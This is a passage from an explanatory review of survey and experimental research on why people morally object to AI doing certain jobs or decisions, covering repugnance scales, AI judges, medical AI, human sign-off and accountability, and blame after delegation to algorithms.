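Friis and Riley also measured moral opposition directly, with a seven-item scale of what they call moral repugnance. Downes and colleagues quote two of the items: that machines should be kept out of the job "no matter how advanced AI becomes", and that the person would feel betrayed to learn that someone was using AI in it. Each person's answers gave a score from 1 to 7, and an occupation's score was the average across its raters. Friis and Riley classed an occupation as morally repugnant to automate if the whole 95% confidence interval around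 its average lay above the midpoint of 4, morally permissible if the whole interval lay below 4, and ambivalent if the interval included 4.

About 12% of occupations were classified as repugnant. The economics blog post *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026) lists some of the highest and lowest scores.

| Strong moral opposition | Score | Little moral opposition | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
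| Clergy | 5.91 | Biostatisticians | 2.54 |
| Childcare workers | 5.86 | Switchboard operators | 2.52 |
| Marriage and family therapists | 5.64 | Transportation planners | 2.38 |
| Administrative law judges, adjudicators and hearing officers | 5.62 | Search marketing strategists | 2.31 |
| Athletes and sports competitors | 5.52 | File clerks | 2.17 |

Some objections to using AI have nothing to do with how well it performs. Sports are the clearest example, since people still want human sprinters even though cars have been faster for more than a century.

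People morally oppose using AI in some jobs it can already do. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, a summary of the study, calls these jobs, such as school psychology and fraud examination, "moral friction zones". In "latent zones", such as the work of cashiers and conveyor operators, people would accept more automation than AI can yet deliver. Friis and Riley also found that the occupations people resist automating tend to pay more and disproportionately employ White and female workers. They warn that this resistance could reinforce economic and racial inequality, though it could also somewhat reduce inequality between men and women.

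### The occupations in between

Majority support and moral repugnance are separate measures, so an occupation can have neither. This was true of about 30% of all occupations, if none of the repugnant 12% had majority support in the advanced scenario. Most people did not want AI to take over these occupations, even if it was better and cheaper, but they did not clearly condemn the idea either.

A person can prefer that a human do a task without thinking it morally wrong for a machine to do it. *What will remain for people to do*, an essay on work after AI outperforms people at everything, distinguishes "preference limits" on automation, where people prefer an un-automated process, from "moral limits", where they believe a human has to exercise moral judgement. Someone may like buying bread from a baker she knows without objecting morally to a bakery run by machines. She might keep that preference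 however good the machine's bread became, but she would probably not want to forbid others to buy it. Worry about jobs could also keep support for automating an occupation below half, even if people do not consider the occupation sacred.

The middle group is also partly a product of small samples. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, which is plausible on a seven-point scale, 25 ratings give a confidence interval of roughly 0.7 points either way, so any occupation averaging between 3.3 and 4.7 would count as ambivalent. An average of 4 could mean that everyone was lukewarm, or that half were outraged and half did not mind.

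Some of the ambivalence may also come from asking about whole occupations. A childcare worker comforts a crying toddler and also fills in attendance records, and a rater who would delegate only the records has to give one answer for both. Downes and colleagues asked academics and communications professionals which tasks they did and did not use generative AI for, and why. Some reasons were practical, such as inaccurate outputs, and others were ethical, such as dishonesty or lack of respect. People often drew the line between two closely related tasks. One academic would let AI suggest the key points for a lecture but not write the whole lecture, because "that wouldn't be my contribution". A marketer would let it extend an existing promotional image but not create a whole show poster.

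The near-universal support for AI assistants also suggests that many objections on principle are to AI replacing people, not assisting them. The Poznań article describes the 94–96% support as a share of respondents, but the study's other headline figures are shares of occupations. If this one is too, then at least half of the occupations considered morally repugnant to automate are ones where most people would accept an AI assistant.

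*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, uses three statements to measure opposition to autonomous weapons. One, which has a similar limit, is that machines should never be allowed to make life-and-death decisions "without human control". Someone can agree with this and still let a machine find and track targets, as long as a person decides whether to fire.

### Opponents who say that no benefit would change their minds

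Friis and Riley compared occupations. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a psychology preprint by Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, instead examines how many of the people who oppose AI do so on moral grounds.

According to a summary in Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026), the researchers first analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found slightly more moral language about AI than about genetically modified (GM) food or vaccines. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The headlines are evidence about public debate, but weak evidence about readers' views, since journalists choose headlines partly to attract attention.

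The surveys are more direct. Representative samples of Americans gave their views on several uses of AI, including art, legal tools and romantic companions. The share who opposed AI outright ranged from 6% to 44%. Most of these opponents showed three signs of moral conviction, which psychologists had earlier used to study attitudes to GM food. *Genetically Engineered Foods and Moral Absolutism*, a German study, shows how such questions work. It asked opponents whether they agreed with statements along these lines:

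- *Consequence insensitivity*: it should be prohibited, however great the benefits and however small the risks.
- *Quantity insensitivity*: allowing a little of it is just as wrong as allowing it without restriction.
- *Universalism*: it would be wrong even in a country where everyone thought it was right.

The first is the test from the start of this section, put as a single question. Only opponents were asked it, so "most opponents" can still be a small part of the public. A majority of opponents could be little more than 3% of everyone surveyed where 6% opposed a use of AI, but would be at least 22% where 44% did. In the introduction to Oldemburgo de Mello's essay following up the research, *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026), her supervisor stresses that the moralizers are a minority, though a loud one.

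People who condemned one use of AI tended to condemn others, and a single underlying factor explained this pattern best. Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues interpret that factor as a general moral sentiment about AI, but distrust of the companies that make AI could produce the same pattern. One person can be more opposed than another to every use of AI while both object more to AI companions than to legal tools. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding by Wheeler and colleagues that general attitudes to AI added nothing once they knew how far a person trusted an agent with a particular task.

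Opponents with moral objections typically gave practical reasons when they explained themselves. The summary on Marginal Revolution goes too far in treating this as rationalization and concluding that someone whose reasons fail one after another is feeling rather than thinking. People who think a practice is wrong often also think it does harm, and they may mention the harm because they expect it to persuade. It is also not irrational in itself to rule something out regardless of what it would achieve. Most people would not let a hospital take organs from an unwilling patient, however many lives this would save.

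### Predicting acceptability from five perceived qualities

*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) may help show what people would still object to if AI performed better. The researchers tried to predict how acceptable people find a use of AI from a few qualities they see in it. They listed 100 uses, half personal and half organizational, including 20 that concerned the treatment of AI itself, such as thanking an assistant. Each of 589 Americans saw 12 uses, ticked which of five descriptions applied (risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), and rated how acceptable each use was from 1 to 7. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons was rated least acceptable, at 1.31.

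Eriksson and colleagues tested their predictions by fitting the model to 99 uses at a time and predicting the average rating of the one left out. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the differences between uses. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%, so the other three qualities add information beyond risk and benefit.

The estimates for organizational uses show how this relates to performance. The score for each quality below is the share of people who ticked it, from 0 to 1.

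*acceptability = 5.92 − 1.64 × risky + 1.05 × beneficial − 2.27 × dishonest − 2.62 × unnatural − 0.99 × reduces accountability*

Suppose 20% of people consider each of two workplace uses of AI dishonest, and 60% think each reduces accountability. The only difference is that 40% find the first use unnatural and 90% the second. Better performance should mainly reduce the perceived risk and increase the perceived benefit.

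| Perceived risk and benefit | Unnatural to 40% | Unnatural to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Risky to 60%, beneficial to 50% | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| Risky to 10%, beneficial to 80% | 4.5 | 3.2 |

The improvement adds 1.1 points to both, taking the first use past the neutral point of 4 but leaving the second well below it. If respondents could give only yes-or-no answers, the first would be recorded as an objection to performance and the second as an objection in principle, although performance mattered equally in both cases and other concerns remained. Occupations that stay below majority support in Friis and Riley's advanced scenario may likewise have become much more acceptable.

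The example assumes that a change in how people see one use would have the same effect as the differences between uses in the survey, but nobody has shown this. For organizational uses, the effect of benefit was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

People may also tick "unnatural" simply because they disapprove of a use. To try to correct for this, Eriksson and colleagues averaged the perceptions of two groups for each use, those who found it acceptable and those who found it unacceptable, so that a use could not seem more unnatural merely because it had more opponents. The five qualities then explained 46.6% of the differences in acceptance. This is a much better guide than the headline figure to how much the perceived qualities explain, though the correction may also remove some of their real influence.

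Supporters and opponents largely agreed about which uses were riskier (their ratings had a correlation of 0.69), but agreed much less about which were beneficial (0.20). Evidence that an AI system is safe may therefore do little to persuade opponents who don't see its benefit.

### The argument from the test, and three objections

Friis and Riley conclude that most resistance to automation will fade as AI improves, while a small part will remain. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

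1. An objection that is only about performance disappears when a person supposes that AI performs well enough.
2. When people answer the second question, they really do suppose this, and they keep the rest of the case the same.
3. Their answers match what they would accept if the case became real.
4. So better performance would remove the objections of those who changed their answer, and would not remove the objections of those who still refused.
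5. So as AI improves, resistance will fade where people changed their answer and remain where they did not.

The first step is true by definition, but the second and third are claims about how people answer surveys, and they could be false. The last step also assumes that people will notice when AI improves and that their principles will stay the same.

**People may not believe the premise.** Someone asked to imagine that AI is a better therapist than any human may still picture the chatbot she knows. Psychologists have debated the same problem with GM food. Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Evidence for Absolute Moral Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, found that 64% of Americans opposed genetic modification of food, and that 71% of these opponents wanted it prohibited whatever the risks and benefits. Gray and Schein (2016), in *No Absolutism Here*, replied that these supposed absolutists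 also saw GM food as harmful and useless, and could not imagine a world in which it was neither. They compared the survey question to asking whether child prostitution should be prohibited however great its benefits. Nearly everyone would say yes, but they object because it harms children. When Gray and Schein reanalysed the data, perceived risk predicted support for regulation even more strongly among the supposed absolutists than among others.

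*Is Opposition to Genetically Modified Food "Morally Absolutist"?* added five new studies. Many supposed absolutists had misunderstood the question or could not give it a valid answer. When the researchers clarified the question and screened out people who could not answer it, absolutism fell to near zero. When they helped opponents imagine a world in which GM food was safe and useful, most were willing to welcome it in that world.

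One reply is that people can believe something is harmful and also object to it on principle. Most people would not drop their objection to child prostitution if an economist showed them a benefit, because they would think a benefit was the wrong sort of reason. Screening may also remove some of the people with the firmest principles, if refusing to entertain the supposition is part of what they believe. Inbar, Scott and Rozin later found, in *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, that 93.1% of French opponents and 87.4% of German ones claimed to be insensitive to consequences. But the critics doubt people's own claims about this, so the new figures don't answer them.

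Friis and Riley's participants changed their answers about many jobs, so they could evidently imagine better AI doing them. They may not have been able to imagine it for clergy or therapists, because it is hard to say what outperforming a human would mean in those jobs. The repugnance scale is more vulnerable to the objection, since "no matter how advanced AI becomes" has the same form as the disputed question about GM food. The 12% therefore probably overestimates the share of occupations that would stay off-limits to an AI that people could see working well.

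**Moral objections stated in surveys predicted less AI use later.** People may say in a survey that they would never use AI for something, then use it when it benefits them. To test this, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues invited participants from two of their surveys back, 75 and 573 days later, for a task in which using AI would benefit them. People whose moralization scores had been one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less, or about six times for every ten times someone with an average score used it.

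People's stated objections predicted their behavior more than a year and a half later, even though acting on them meant giving up a benefit. This is good evidence that the objections are not just talk. However, using AI less often is not the same as refusing it, and people who moralize AI may also use it less because they trust it less or have less practice with it. The task is also weak evidence of how people would respond to larger temptations, such as an AI therapist for someone who faces months on a waiting list.

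Arguments can also change a moral objection. *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes* reports three experiments, with 4,756 US adults in total, that tested messages against crime-surveillance technology and hiring algorithms. Non-moral arguments persuaded people and also made their attitudes less moralized. Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2019) report in a conference talk, *In Europe and the United States, Most GE Food Opposition is Moral*, that moral opposition to GM food responds specifically to moral counter-arguments. Better performance would not remove an objection of principle, but other things might, which is a reason to doubt the last step of the argument as a long-term forecast.

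**A principle may be a summary of past failures.** A person who says that no machine should ever sentence a defendant may have read about several unjust decisions by algorithms and drawn a general rule from them. She no longer thinks about error rates when she applies the rule, but she would not have adopted it if the algorithms had worked. Purcell and Bonnefon offer some support for this in *Humans Feel Too Special for Machines to Score Their Morals*, which reports four experiments on AI that scores people's moral character. How acceptable people found such scoring was related to how good they expected the scores to be, so their objections rested at least partly on how well they expected the AI to perform.

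Past failures explain some objections better than others. Few people have met an AI priest, so the score for clergy more likely reflects the value people place on having a person in the role than a record of AI priests who failed. Even where past failures did lead to a rule, the rule may be sensible. Someone who has heard many false promises about a technology has good reason to keep her rule when asked in a survey to imagine that the latest promise is true.

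Her refusal would still fade after a long enough record of good results, so the test would have misclassified it. Asking her what AI would have to do, and for how long, to change her mind could distinguish her from someone with a lasting principle. If she answers "ten years of sentencing without a scandal", her objection is about performance, and she has a high standard of proof.

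## Decisions about people: moral judgement and individual circumstances

A parole board has to judge whether a prisoner has changed enough to be released. People may oppose letting AI make that decision for any of three reasons. They may think a moral decision requires understanding and feeling what is at stake, and that a machine can do neither. They may expect AI to treat the prisoner as a typical case and miss his particular circumstances. Or they may see the question as a matter of opinion and think computers are only good at tasks with measurable answers.

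People often hold these reasons together, but they need different solutions. More information about the prisoner might keep the machine from missing something about his case, but it would not give the machine compassion. Some tasks, such as choosing a film, can also seem subjective without involving morality.

### Whether a machine understands what is at stake

Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, report nine studies of life-and-death decisions. In most of them, one group read about a person making a decision and another read about a computer making the same decision. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for that person or computer to decide.

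| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in a dangerous moment on the road | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 |
| Whether to release a prisoner on parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 |
| Whether to fire a missile at a suspected terrorist | Misses him and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 |
| Whether to operate on a child at risk of paralysis | Child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 |
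| The same operation | Child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 |

People preferred the human even when the operation succeeded, but they may have thought the computer was lucky and would do worse than a doctor next time. Bigman and Gray therefore gave other participants success rates and asked them to choose between a doctor and a computer. Only 7% chose the computer when both succeeded 75% of the time, but 72% chose it when its success rate was 95%.

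Most people in that comparison put performance first. But when participants saw only the doctor or only the computer, they didn't find either one clearly more acceptable with a 95% success rate than with a 75% rate. Patients rarely see two providers' success rates side by side, so this result may be closer to what happens in a hospital.

Bigman and Gray attribute the aversion to how people perceive minds. Participants rated the parole computer's capacity to think and plan at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.88 for a human committee. They rated its capacity to feel at 1.20, compared with 3.70 for the committee. Statistically, these perceptions accounted for much of the difference in acceptability. But as with the survey answers about trust, the ratings of mind and acceptability may partly reflect a single attitude, and some participants may have rated the computer's mind lower because they already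 disapproved of using it.

It is especially unclear whether a machine's perceived capacity to feel affects how acceptable people find it as a decision-maker. In the story with the successful operation, the perceived capacity to think helped explain the results, but the perceived capacity to feel had no clear effect. In another study, participants heard a computer either speak expressively and describe its own emotions or speak in a flat voice. Those who heard the expressive version rated its capacity to feel higher (1.95 against 1.14) but found it hardly more acceptable as a decision-maker (2.43 against 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that an emotional machine may also seem unnerving.

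People may expect a machine to reach a different verdict from a human. In four studies with 2,604 people, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, Myers and Everett found that participants expected AI advisers to be more utilitarian, meaning more willing to harm one person for a greater overall benefit. Participants also distrusted advisers who reasoned that way. Someone with this expectation could object to an AI surgeon or judge without caring whether it has feelings.

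Language models can now discuss moral questions fluently, but a person can admire a model's reasoning about an operation and still want a surgeon to decide. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* reports on a 2024 study by Aharoni and colleagues, in which people rated a language model's moral commentary as better than commentary written by humans. The participants were judging short written comments, with no conversation and no decision to hand over, so the study doesn't show whether they would let a model decide.

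### What is particular to one's own case

Patients worry that AI is less able than a human to take account of their characteristics and circumstances. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019) call this concern uniqueness neglect in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*. In their experiments, people were less likely to use a medical service when AI provided it, and were willing to pay less for it.

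Several results suggest that uniqueness neglect was part of the cause. Resistance was stronger among people who saw themselves as more unusual. Longoni and colleagues also found that it disappeared when they described the AI's care as personalised, when the care was for someone else, or when the AI only supported a human doctor's decision. The result about other patients is the strongest evidence, because a machine's lack of compassion should matter just as much when someone else is ill. But Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a computer deciding about a child they did not know. Uniqueness neglect can't easily explain that, so the two worries seem to be distinct.

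Longoni and colleagues also concluded that people resisted medical AI even when it performed better than a human. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, showed that this was misleading by going back to three of the experiments, on skin cancer screening, emergency triage and pacemaker surgery. Participants had compared a human provider with an alternative, either AI or another human, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant no preference. Average ratings favoured the AI when it was somewhat better than the human (4.64 to 5.25) and more so when it was much better (5.48 to 5.97). People therefore preferred the better AI to the worse human, but less strongly than they preferred a better human to a worse one.

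Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute* that they see resistance as one consideration that people weigh against others, such as cost and performance. On that view, AI starts at a disadvantage but can overcome it by being sufficiently better in other respects, which leaves little to dispute.

These experiments predate today's chatbots. A system that takes a patient's history and asks follow-up questions may seem much less likely to overlook her circumstances than the systems people imagined in 2019. The effect of describing care as personalised suggests this, but being told that care is personalised is different from having a conversation in which a patient can find out whether the system has understood her.

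### Tasks that seem subjective

*Let the Machine Decide* (Castelo, Bos and Lehmann, 2019) summarises six experiments on how the kind of task affects trust in algorithms. People trusted algorithms more with tasks they saw as objective, such as analysing data or giving directions, than with those they saw as subjective, such as hiring employees or recommending romantic partners.

In an experiment with real online advertisements, 1.8% of people clicked on an ad for a human financial adviser and 1.6% on an ad for a financial algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1% for the human and 0.5% for the algorithm. Clicks are real behaviour, but they measure interest in an ad, and many people who click would never take the advice.

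People's views of which tasks are objective can change. In Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, an ad for algorithmic dating advice that claimed research favours choosing a partner using quantifiable data drew more clicks than a neutral ad. In another experiment, Castelo and colleagues asked people to predict a stock index, telling some that prices depend on numerical indicators and others that they depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance on the algorithm was 0.41 with the first description and 0.22 with the second. The difference nearly disappeared when participants had read that algorithms can create art and understand emotions.

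This suggests that the objection is largely about performance. People who think a task calls for intuition expect a machine to do it badly, but less so when they hear that machines can do intuitive things or that the task is really about numbers. The dating ad may have worked simply by telling people that the method was effective. But Castelo and colleagues warn that evidence of an algorithm's success persuades people less when they see a task as subjective. This makes sense, because it's hard to define success in choosing a partner or an employee.

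*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) found no systematic preference for human answers over algorithmic ones. Participants in the experiment evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether the source was a human or an algorithm. As with the moral commentary, they could judge the quality of the text for themselves, whereas a job applicant has to agree to an AI assessment before she can judge its quality.

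She may also be right that the AI would do a smaller job than the person it replaces. *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, a law article, argues that experiments on algorithm aversion give the human and the algorithm exactly the same task, which rarely happens in practice. A recruiter who scores applications can also phone a candidate about a gap in her CV. If an algorithm can only score them, preferring the recruiter is not algorithm aversion in the strict sense, even if their scores are equally accurate.

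### Applying rules that others have settled

A company may decide not to buy from factories that use forced labour, and then need someone to check its suppliers. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, tested whether people mind AI less in the checking role. In the first four experiments, participants read about a company that had a financial incentive to cut corners and had put either an AI system or a human in charge of compliance with its ethical standards.

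People were slightly more willing to buy the company's shoes when AI did the checking (4.88 against 4.53 on a seven-point scale). The AI's advantage was larger in a story about a bank (5.24 against 4.21), where the measure combined willingness to use the bank with approval of the arrangement. Participants also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives.

To test whether this explained the AI's advantage, Nyilasy and colleagues told some participants that the AI or the human had put profit before ethics in the past. If the explanation was right, the advantage should have shrunk, but it stayed at about 0.3 points. Participants still suspected the human more than the AI, though, so the experiment had not made the two seem equally suspect and could not confirm or rule out the explanation.

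The fifth experiment directly compared the role of applying standards the company had already adopted with that of deciding what the standards should be. Participants used a slider to say whether an AI or a human would bring about more ethical outcomes, with 100 most favourable to the AI. The average was 46.9 for applying standards and 34.5 for deciding them. When the role was to decide the standards, 52% of participants explained their answer by saying that moral situations are emotional, subjective or complex enough to need a human, compared with 33% when it was to apply them.

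The kind of role clearly matters, but people did not prefer AI even for applying rules. The 153 participants differed widely in their views, and their average of 46.9 is too close to the midpoint to show a preference either way. The AI did better in the earlier experiments, where nobody had to choose between it and a human. All the participants judged as customers. A factory owner whose contract depended on the AI's finding might worry much more about whether it understood her circumstances.

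According to *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?*, an article for lawyers in Advocate Magazine, most court cases hardly call on a judge's conscience, while others depend entirely on which values should prevail. The article adds that a case that seems routine can become a hard one. A court that sent only routine cases to AI would therefore need some way to notice when a case it had sent turned out to be hard.

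### AI judges, hearings and a human final say

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) asked Americans to rate the fairness of court procedures in a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a sentencing. They varied whether the judge was human or AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether a person could understand the decision. Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, a difference the researchers call the human-AI fairness gap.

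A hearing raised the ratings of AI judges as well as human ones, so participants saw some value in a hearing before an AI. This does not mean that an AI judge seems as fair as a human judge when both hold hearings. The gap could close when the procedures were unequal, for example when only the AI held a hearing. A court too busy to hear everyone could realistically face that choice.

In an exploratory analysis, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that beliefs about how accurate and thorough the judge was explained more of the gap than beliefs about whether the judge understood the person or gave her a voice. This suggests that much of the objection to AI judges is about performance.

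Giving a human the final say can make decisions that involve AI seem fairer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 7,651 participants, some of whom read about a human judge who received an algorithm's recommendation but made the final decision. People rated this procedure as fair as one with only a human judge, even when the judge gave the recommendation minimal scrutiny. Among Black liberals, though, having a human judge decide closed only part of the gap in perceived fairness between AI and human judges.

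Other experiments had similar results. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found that participants viewed decisions made by a human and an AI together much like human decisions, and rated decisions by AI alone as less fair. *Fair governance with humans and machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) examined policing, school admissions and refugee placement, and found that human involvement could make automated decisions seem fairer. In Bigman and Gray's surgery story, 64% of participants wanted a doctor to decide with the computer's advice, 32% wanted the doctor alone and 4% wanted the computer alone.

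These results make it hard to tell which of the three worries a human judge relieves. A judge who barely looks at a case cannot add much compassion or notice much about the defendant. People may value having a human in authority regardless of how she uses that authority, or they may assume that she looked more carefully than she did in the story. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn that this makes "human-washing" possible, where token oversight makes a bad algorithmic process look legitimate.

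### Two identical verdicts

In a hypothetical theft trial, a judge and an AI both hear the whole case, find the defendant guilty and give the same written reasons. They made equally few mistakes in past cases where the truth later came out. If the defendant learns that the AI's verdict is the one that counts, does he still have anything to object to?

He could object that the AI may be less accurate for people like him. Suppose the judge and the AI each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 cases. The judge's mistakes fall evenly across all kinds of defendants, so someone with an unusual case has a 5% risk of a wrong verdict. The AI makes 32 of its 50 mistakes among the 100 most unusual defendants, so their risk is 32%. This is a good reason to worry about individual circumstances even when overall accuracy is equal. A defender of the AI would answer that the court can check the AI's record in unusual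 cases, and that a tired judge may overlook more than the AI. If their records in such cases are equally good, the objection fails.

Subjectivity matters less in deciding whether the defendant took the goods, which is a question of fact, than in sentencing him, where nobody can measure whether two years or three is the accurate answer. Someone defending AI sentencing can point out that the judge's sentence can't be checked for accuracy either, and that another judge might have chosen a different one. This is a fair reply to anyone who trusts human sentences because they are accurate, but it gives no reason to hand the choice to AI.

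The man may also care that no one with a conscience decided his case. Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) argue in *The Technology of Outrage* that conscience makes people spend more time on decisions with moral weight, and that it is dehumanising for a machine to tell a person what he is worth. The defender would say that any care which improves verdicts already shows up in the judge's accuracy, and that care which changes nothing does not help the man. Courts also don't overturn convictions because the judge felt nothing when deciding the case.

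But finding him guilty also means blaming him, and he may want blame to come only from someone who knows what it is like to be blamed. This is an objection of principle, because making the AI more accurate would not resolve it. It seems reasonable for a criminal conviction but much weaker for a parking fine, which involves little blame. The defender can still ask how much of a burden the man, or the public, should accept for a human verdict, such as longer waits for trial.

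He might add that nobody really listened to him. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia cite the legal theorist Lon Fuller, who held that courts are distinctive because the parties take part by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments. They also cite Jeremy Waldron, who held that such procedures respect people by treating them as having a view of their own. If the AI cannot respond to reasons, the man's hearing was a sham. The defender could test this by changing one of the man's arguments and seeing whether the verdict changes when it should. An AI that passed would respond to reasons in the way that matters for the result, though the man could still doubt that it understood them.

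A judge can also refuse to reach a result that is legally correct but unacceptable. She did not refuse here, but the man may value having been before someone who could. Bridewell and colleagues suggest giving AI a similar ability through a second stage that checks each proposed decision against explicit norms and can reject it. This would help with problems its designers had foreseen, but less with unforeseen ones, where a judge's conscience is most useful.

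Whatever the man thinks of the verdict, he will probably want to know who is responsible if it is wrong and whether he can appeal. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) describes appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard. A defender of AI verdicts can accept this because appeals correct errors, but people may also want them for other reasons.

Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, ran an experiment with 1,919 American job seekers. Each made eight choices between two imaginary hiring systems that differed at random in who decided, how often they wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and whether rejected applicants could ask for a human review. Having a human decide, after the AI had made suggestions or screened applicants, raised the chance that people chose a system by 27 percentage points.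 Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% raised it by about as much (28.5 points), and the right to a human review raised it by 15.6 points.

The review's effect on people's choices differed by less than 5 percentage points, and probably by less than 3, between systems with a 10% error rate and those with a 30% error rate. If people valued the review only because it corrects errors, they should have valued it more in a system that made more of them. Suppose they expected it to reverse half of all wrongful rejections, which would help 5 in every 100 qualified applicants at the 10% error rate and 15 at the 30% rate. Each additional percentage point of errors made people about 1.4 points less likely to choose a system, so the review's effect should have risen from about 7 points to 21.

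If applicants expected the review to reverse very few errors, they would not have valued it much more at the higher error rate, but error correction could then explain only a small part of the 15.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with people valuing such procedures partly for their own sake. They could not conclude this about having a human decide, because its value may have changed with the error rate, though they found no support for the idea that it rose.

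A simpler explanation is that people don't do this arithmetic. An applicant who wants a second chance in case the AI misjudges her may want it about equally whether the error rate is 10% or 30%, since both sound like a serious risk. The experiment also didn't include an error-free system or information on how often reviews succeeded. Offering a review that never changes the decision would better test whether people value being heard by a human for its own sake.

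## Accountability and laws that require a human decision

A patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for her operation may want more than a corrected decision. She may also want an explanation, compensation, and some consequence for whoever was at fault. Many people see this as a reason to keep grave decisions in human hands, and several laws now require a person to make or oversee them. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

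1. Only someone who can answer for a grave decision should make it.
2. An AI system cannot answer for a decision.
3. So a person should make every grave decision.

If the argument is sound, it supports an objection in principle, because even an AI that made fewer mistakes than a doctor could not answer for the ones it did make.

### Answering for a decision and making it

Answering for a decision can mean giving the reasons for it, repairing the damage or accepting punishment. An AI system can give reasons, but they may not be what led to its decision. It has no money of its own to pay compensation and little to lose from punishment. For the most part, then, today's AI systems cannot answer for their decisions.

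But a company can answer for what its AI does. It can compensate the patient, and a regulator can fine it or take away its licence. Courts already hold employers liable for their employees' negligence without expecting employers to do the work themselves. Someone has to answer for a grave decision, but under the first premise the same person must also make it.

A defender of sign-off can reply that holding a company liable is a poor substitute for holding a person liable. A large company may treat fines as a cost of business, and a small one may go bankrupt before it has compensated anyone. A doctor who could lose her licence has a reason to check each file carefully, while executives never see the file. This argument is reasonable, but it is about incentives and depends on the facts. If the threat of lawsuits made a company test its AI more thoroughly than the threat of losing her licence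 made a doctor check a file, the same reasoning would favour making the company liable. The threat to the doctor also helps only if she can change the outcome.

### People who sign without control

Elish (2019), *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the moral and legal blame when an automated system fails, without having had much control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who built and ran it.

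Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with a clogging pipe and told workers to cut corners when testing valves. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on human error.

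Elish does not deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that they were blamed out of proportion to their control. The same is true of another of her cases, the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been looking at her phone and was partly to blame, but Uber had chosen to have one person monitor a car that usually drove itself.

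The argument that human approval ensures accountability has a serious problem. An employer can meet the requirement by having a clerk approve hundreds of AI decisions a day. If one of them seriously harms someone, the clerk can be blamed, though she had neither the time nor the information to prevent it. Sign-off makes a person accountable in a useful sense only if she could have found the error and refused to approve the decision.

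### Who escapes blame after delegating

The people who delegate to machines may get too little blame, unlike operators, who may get too much. In 2017, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system when its fares rose after its rival Air Berlin went bankrupt. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) tested whether people can avoid blame by delegating to machines.

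The study's 149 participants, at a German university, each solved ten logic puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's bonus. The delegate was another participant for one group and an algorithm for the other. The algorithm made as many mistakes as the people in the room. Participants could also raise or cut, by up to €4, the pay of the person who had made this choice for them. They set the amount in advance for each combination of choice and outcome.

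When the outcome was bad, people who had relied on their own work received an average reward of €0.85, while those who had delegated to the algorithm received €1.30. Delegating to another person made almost no difference (€0.73 against €0.83). The evidence that delegating to an algorithm helps more than delegating to a person is weak, however, because the first gap only just reached statistical significance and Feier and colleagues tested each gap separately, which does not establish that the two gaps differ.

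These results are compatible with Elish's cases because she describes someone beside the machine when it fails, whereas Feier and colleagues studied someone who handed the decision over. A manager who gives a decision to AI and appoints a junior employee to approve it could benefit from both effects, but no experiment has tested this combination.

### Delegation and dishonesty

Delegation can also change what people ask for. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, many of which used a die-roll test of honesty. Participants saw ten rolls in private and earned one cent for each point they reported, so honest reports earned about 35 cents on average and always claiming a six earned 60 cents.

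The first study randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
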